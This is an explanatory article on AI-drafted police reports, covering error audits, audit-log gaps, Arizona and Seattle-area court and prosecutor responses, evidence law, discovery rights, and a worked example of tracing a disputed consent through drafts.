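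| 300 | 1% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 18 |

A police chief might read 30 reports, find no errors and tell the council that the software is accurate, but the software could still be making an error in one of every eleven reports.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewer notices every serious error. If she notices only 80% of them, the limit for 300 reports rises from 1% to about 1.25%. That is another reason to have a second reviewer check some of the same reports. The limit also applies only to the six months she sampled, not to any later version of the software.

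If each report takes an hour to check, one person can check 300 in about eight weeks. At $60 an hour, the audit would cost $18,000. Atlanta's contract with Axon, which also covers the fire and corrections departments, costs $97.4 million over ten years, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. An audit like this would add less than 0.2% to the contract's average annual cost.

### What the logs can't show

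Even with every log and draft, the auditor will be unable to answer some questions:

- **What the officer told the software.** Her notes for the draft are missing, as in the example of the pills.
- **What was in the form.** In Axon's own records system, Draft One also uses whatever the officer has already entered in the report's other fields. A wrong name there can end up in the narrative, and someone may have corrected the field since.
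- **Which model wrote the draft.** The log entries in Axon's guide identify the user, the recordings and the officer's answers, but not the version of the software. The auditor has to compare dates with Axon's release notes, which may not mention every change.
- **How carefully anyone read it.** A signature shows that the officer typed her name. It doesn't show that she played the recording, or that her sergeant read past the first paragraph.
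- **Why an incident type changed.** The log has the same entries for a corrected mistake and a deliberate way around a block.
- **Whether the officer used other AI.** If she pasted her notes into a public chatbot, Axon's logs contain nothing about it.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps, but only while officers still remember. The officer in Las Cruces couldn't tell his own sentences from the software's by the time investigators asked. The auditor would do better to sample 50 reports a month than 300 at the end of six months. She would interview officers within weeks of the incident, and if an update made the drafts worse, she might notice before officers wrote another 5,000 reports.

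## Using AI-assisted reports in court

An audit estimates how often reports contain errors, but a court deals with one report and one defendant. Criminal procedure gives lawyers strong ways to check a report, including cross-examination and court orders for records, but most cases end before anyone uses them.

### Before a trial

A prosecutor reads the report to decide whether to file charges, and officers rely on similar narratives when they ask for warrants. After an arrest without a warrant, a judge must promptly decide whether there was probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime), often with only the officer's written statement as evidence. According to an article in Criminal Legal News, reports also influence pretrial detention, motions to exclude evidence and plea bargains. The article summarizes the work of law professor Andrew Ferguson, whose *Generative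 Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* was the first law review article on the subject.

Few police reports are tested at trial, because most defendants plead guilty. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas account for 94% of state convictions. In an ACLU paper, *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, Stanley (2024) points out that in minor cases the report is often the only account of the incident apart from the defendant's. A defendant who can plead guilty and go home the same day has little reason to wait in jail until a lawyer has time to watch the body camera video.

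Errors can also hurt the prosecution. In *AI-Generated Police Reports*, a brief for the prosecutors' network Fair and Just Prosecution, Green (2025) gives the example of an officer who sees drugs on top of a glove compartment during a lawful stop. If the software writes that the drugs were inside it, a lawful search may look illegal, and a court may exclude the evidence.

### Two decisions in Arizona

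In November 2026, an Arizona court refused to rely on an AI-assisted report. A state trooper had arrested a driver on an interstate in Phoenix on October 29. The trooper reported a speed of about 100 miles per hour, a smell of alcohol, open containers, and all six signs of intoxication in field sobriety tests. The report ended with a notice that Truleo's AI had helped generate it. Daniel Fenzel, a Maricopa County Superior Court commissioner, said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations, so he could not find probable cause and released the driver. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) reports that the order did not prevent the case from going forward.

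The notice also stated that all the facts came from the officer's own account, according to *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026). That makes the decision look too strict, because probable cause is a low standard and judges routinely find it from secondhand information. If the trooper swore to the facts, it shouldn't matter much who worded the report. But the notice didn't explain what the software had contributed or how the trooper had checked it, and Fenzel had no original draft to compare with the report. The refusal did have a downside, since the driver then missed his next court date.

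Fenzel's second decision concerned a domestic dispute in Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, where police had used Draft One. He found probable cause for two misdemeanors but not for the most serious charge, felony aggravated assault, mainly because the suspect, according to the narrative, had made no specific threats and had not moved toward the alleged victim. He remarked separately that "the weight of evidence is limited" because the court knew little about how much the software had contributed. Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) nevertheless presents the decision as another refusal over AI.

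Gilbert's police had presumably turned off Draft One's default blocks on reports involving arrests and felonies. The officer's disclosure used Axon's standard wording, which doesn't identify the parts the software wrote.

The county's prosecutors responded to the first decision by emailing police agencies a template, as Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. According to Focal News, officers would use it to state that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organization, and that every fact came from their own investigation. The office's police liaison admitted that prosecutors didn't know exactly what judges expected.

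An officer who used Draft One on a body camera recording couldn't honestly sign that statement. The software selects facts from the transcript and writes the narrative, which is much more than correcting grammar. A false disclosure would give a defense lawyer a second error to ask about. A more accurate disclosure would name the recordings the software used, state whether the officer compared the draft with them, and attach the original draft.

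These decisions also give officers an incentive to hide their use of AI where no law requires disclosure, because both officers disclosed it and both cases suffered. Fewer officers will disclose their use of AI if judges treat reports without a disclosure more favorably.

In a federal case in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis described body camera video of an immigration agent giving ChatGPT a brief prompt and asking it to compile a narrative for a use-of-force report. In a two-sentence footnote to a 223-page opinion, she wrote that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports", according to Fortune (2025). She didn't ban the practice. No appeals court appears to have decided how courts should treat AI-drafted police reports.

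### King County and other prosecutors

Prosecutors can refuse AI-assisted reports without waiting for a judge to rule on them. On September 25, 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative produced with the help of AI. Green describes the office as the first in the country to publicly announce such a policy.

In a memo that GeekWire published in full, chief deputy prosecutor Daniel Clark wrote that many AI products didn't meet the security rules for criminal justice information. A version of Draft One did, but he objected that it kept no original draft, didn't track its error rate, and made some errors so small that officers would miss them. In one otherwise excellent report, AI had named an officer who was not at the scene.

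Clark was especially concerned about an officer who testifies that her report is accurate, is proved wrong by the defense, and has no draft to show that the software made the mistake. The prosecutor might then have to put her on a "Brady list", a record of officers whose credibility problems prosecutors must disclose to defendants. Green warns that in the officer's later cases, prosecutors may have to disclose the inaccuracy even if it was unintentional.

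The policy was still in force in April 2025, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025). EFF cited it in December 2025 as a notable response to AI-written reports, and the office does not appear to have publicly withdrawn it. One of Clark's reasons is weaker now that departments can set Draft One to keep original drafts. The office could choose to accept reports only from departments that do so, but it would still have no published error rate for the current version.

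The refusal also depends on police admitting that they used AI, because a prosecutor who receives only the finished text can't reliably detect it. Axios describes an August 2024 complaint that a Seattle sergeant had used ChatGPT, Grammarly and other tools to help write internal reports. The sergeant acknowledged using AI, and the department had no AI policy of its own.

Other prosecutors have been less strict. In Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis, County Attorney Mary Moriarty raised her concerns with police, who assured her they would not use AI for these reports. In Michigan, the Wayne County prosecutor has warned police to "be cautious" (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). By contrast, Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that prosecutors and police agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" on felonies and arrests.

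### Whether the report is admissible

The Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center takes the view that AI-generated reports are likely inadmissible in criminal cases. This is mostly right when the prosecution itself uses a report at trial, but the reason has little to do with AI.

A police report is usually hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow closely, have an exception for public records, but in criminal cases it doesn't cover what police officers observed. So a prosecutor generally can't give the jury a report instead of calling the officer to testify, even if the officer typed every word.

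The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the prosecution can't use an absent witness's formal accusations unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine him. If the officer testifies and answers questions about her report, the right is normally satisfied.

Since nobody can cross-examine the software, the center asked whether an Axon engineer would have to explain AI to the jury in every case. An engineer usually wouldn't have to, because the prosecution relies on the officer's testimony rather than the software's output. The question would become serious if a prosecutor tried to use the draft itself as proof of what happened. Courts have often held that a machine's output isn't hearsay because only a person can make a "statement". That reasoning is harder to apply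 to a language model, which chooses and rewords facts, than to a radar gun, and the center acknowledges that courts haven't settled the matter.

The report can still influence a trial in several ways:

| Use of the report | Ordinary rule | What AI drafting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding probable cause or setting bail | Hearsay is generally allowed | The judge may rely on a false sentence before anyone checks it |
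| Proving what the officer saw | The prosecution generally can't use the report | Very little |
| Refreshing the officer's memory | She may read almost any document, but must then testify from memory | She may think she remembers something she only read |
| Reading the report to the jury because she has forgotten | Allowed if she made or adopted it while her memory was fresh, and it accurately reflects what she knew | The prosecution has to show that she knew the facts, not just that she approved the text |
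| Challenging her testimony | The defense may confront her with an earlier inconsistent statement | The original draft offers another version, but it may not count as her statement |

The fourth use is the most doubtful for AI-assisted reports. The word "adopted" covers sentences the officer didn't write, so she could adopt the software's wording just as she could adopt notes a colleague took for her. But she also has to testify that the record accurately reflects what she once knew. The officer in Las Cruces who couldn't recall which sections AI had generated would have trouble doing that. A detective who drafted a report from another officer's recording would have even more trouble, because he never saw the events.

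Under California's rule, a draft is not the officer's statement, which limits the last use. A defense lawyer there can still ask why the officer signed a sentence that the recording contradicts.

### The officer's memory

The ACLU's strongest argument against the software is about memory. Stanley argues that an officer should give her account before she sees any video or other evidence, because later information can change what a person remembers. If the software writes the account from the recording, the court gets a summary of the recording instead of a second, independent piece of evidence.

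Whether a search was legal generally depends on what the officer knew when she acted, not on what her microphone recorded. Stanley gives the example of an officer who searches someone without good reason. Her camera records a background remark that would have justified the search, but she never heard it. If the software includes the remark in her draft report, she may present it, honestly or not, as her reason.

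Stanley also relies on Ferguson's argument that an officer who has to explain a stop in her own words has to think about whether it was lawful, and that her explanation lets a supervisor see whether she understands the rules. An AI draft can supply a good legal explanation to an officer who never had one. Stanley adds that defendants aren't Axon's customers, so the company has little commercial reason to design the product for them. He wants Axon's instructions to the language model to be public.

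Arizona's state police have given one of the better replies. Raul Garcia, who represents the agency, told ABC News that the trooper remains the author and must complete training before using the tool. The trooper must also compare the draft with body camera footage and other evidence, check times, names, locations and actions, and correct any errors. A supervisor then reviews the report. An officer's unaided memory is imperfect, so a report that she has carefully compared with the video may well be more accurate than one she wrote without watching it.

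The reply answers the objection about accuracy better than the one about memory. The more carefully a trooper checks a draft against the footage, the less independent his account is of the footage. The same is true of an officer who watches the video before writing the report herself, so the memory objection isn't only about AI. It matters most when a case depends on what the officer believed, as in a shooting or a disputed search.

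Stanley suggests that officers instead record a spoken account, that software transcribe and tidy it, and that the department keep the audio. Draft One partly allows this, because officers can dictate. But Axon states that dictation in Axon Evidence leaves no audio or text in the system or its logs. An officer could instead record her account on her body camera before watching any footage, then select that recording for the draft, since Draft One accepts any audio or video file that plays in Axon Evidence. The department would keep a dated record of what she remembered, and she could later add details from the footage and mark them as such.

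### What the defense can demand

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give the defense evidence that is favorable to the defendant and important enough to affect the result. The duty includes evidence that undermines a witness's credibility, and it covers material that the police hold even if the prosecutor has never seen it. The original AI draft of a police report could qualify if, for example, it included a driver's denial that the officer deleted. A draft that differs from the final report only in a street name probably wouldn't qualify.

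*Brady* has two large gaps. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose evidence about a witness's credibility before a guilty plea. A defendant who pleads early may never see the AI draft unless state law requires its disclosure. And under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing evidence that might have helped the defense doesn't violate the Constitution unless the police acted in bad faith. A court probably wouldn't find bad faith if a department had never turned on draft retention. Laws and policies that require departments to keep drafts therefore protect defendants more than *Brady* does.

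State discovery rules can be more generous. In *State of Minnesota vs. Christopher Lee Manska* (Hudson, 2025), the Minnesota Supreme Court ordered prosecutors to produce the audit trail of an Axon dash camera. A jury had convicted Manska of impaired driving and other charges, and he believed that an officer had tampered with the video. The camera normally saved the 30 seconds before a recording started, but his copy lacked them. An Axon engineer had written that the system doesn't let officers alter footage, and that a comparison with the audit trail would prove whether Manska's copy was identical to the original.

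The lower courts refused to order disclosure of the audit trail because they saw no good evidence of tampering. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that they had required Manska to show too much. Under the state's rule, a defendant seeking information that isn't confidential has to show only that it "may relate to" his guilt or innocence. The court took no position on whether anyone had tampered with the video. If the audit trail shows tampering, Manska gets a new hearing on whether to exclude evidence.

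The case didn't involve AI, and the rule applies only in Minnesota. But the reasoning would help a defendant there who wanted the log of a Draft One request, because the defense could use the log, like the camera's audit trail, to test the reliability of evidence and the credibility of the officer behind it.

Getting information about the model itself would be harder. Hudson discusses two earlier Minnesota cases in which drivers wanted the source code of a breath-testing machine. The driver who submitted exhibits showing that an analysis of the code might reveal defects won, while the one who offered no evidence lost. By the same logic, a lawyer who wants Axon's test results or its instructions to the model should begin with a specific failure, such as a sentence that contradicts the recording. She may also need a subpoena, because Axon, not the police, holds most of that material.

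Lawyers should ask for logs by name. In a New York case published by FindLaw, the prosecution certified in June 2023 that it had met its disclosure duties. It had provided body camera "metadata" but not the audit trails. The defense requested the audit trails in July and challenged the certificate in court in August. A request for "all body camera data" could lead to the same dispute over a Draft One log or the original draft of a police report. No published appeals decision appears to settle whether defendants are entitled to such drafts.

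### Tracing a disputed consent

An example in Green's brief shows how a saved draft can help the defense when a report is wrong. An officer asks to search a car. The owner refuses, but his passenger tells him to let the officer look. The officer finds drugs. The signed report states that the owner agreed to the search, and the prosecutor charges him.

His lawyer asks the judge to exclude the drugs. She requests the recording, the transcript, the original draft, the signed report, and the log entries for the draft. The log shows which recordings the software used, whether the officer added a spoken account, and the full text of the statement she signed. The lawyer also asks whether anyone has corrected the transcript since the software wrote the draft. She then checks who gives permission in each version:

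| Recording | Transcript | Original draft | Signed report | Likely source of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Owner | Owner | Owner | Transcription software |
| Passenger | Passenger | Owner | Owner | Drafting model, if the officer added no details first |
| Passenger | Passenger | Passenger | Owner | Officer |
| Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | The recording, so the report is right |

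Without the original draft, the second and third rows would look the same. The lawyer would know the sentence was false, but not whether the model or the officer had changed the speaker.

Even the third row doesn't prove that the officer lied. The owner might have nodded while his passenger was talking, in which case the officer correctly added something the software missed because it works from sound. The lawyer should watch the video before she accuses anyone.

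The judge's decision about the search depends on what happened at the car, not on who wrote the sentence. If the prosecution relies on consent, it has to prove that the owner gave it freely, and a passenger's remark would probably not be enough after the owner had refused. So in the first three rows, the recording would be the lawyer's best evidence. The draft helps the judge decide how far to trust the officer about anything the camera missed. If she claims that the owner changed his mind while her microphone was off, her credibility would suffer little from a transcription error she overlooked, but a great deal from an unexplained edit that turned a passenger's remark into the owner's consent.
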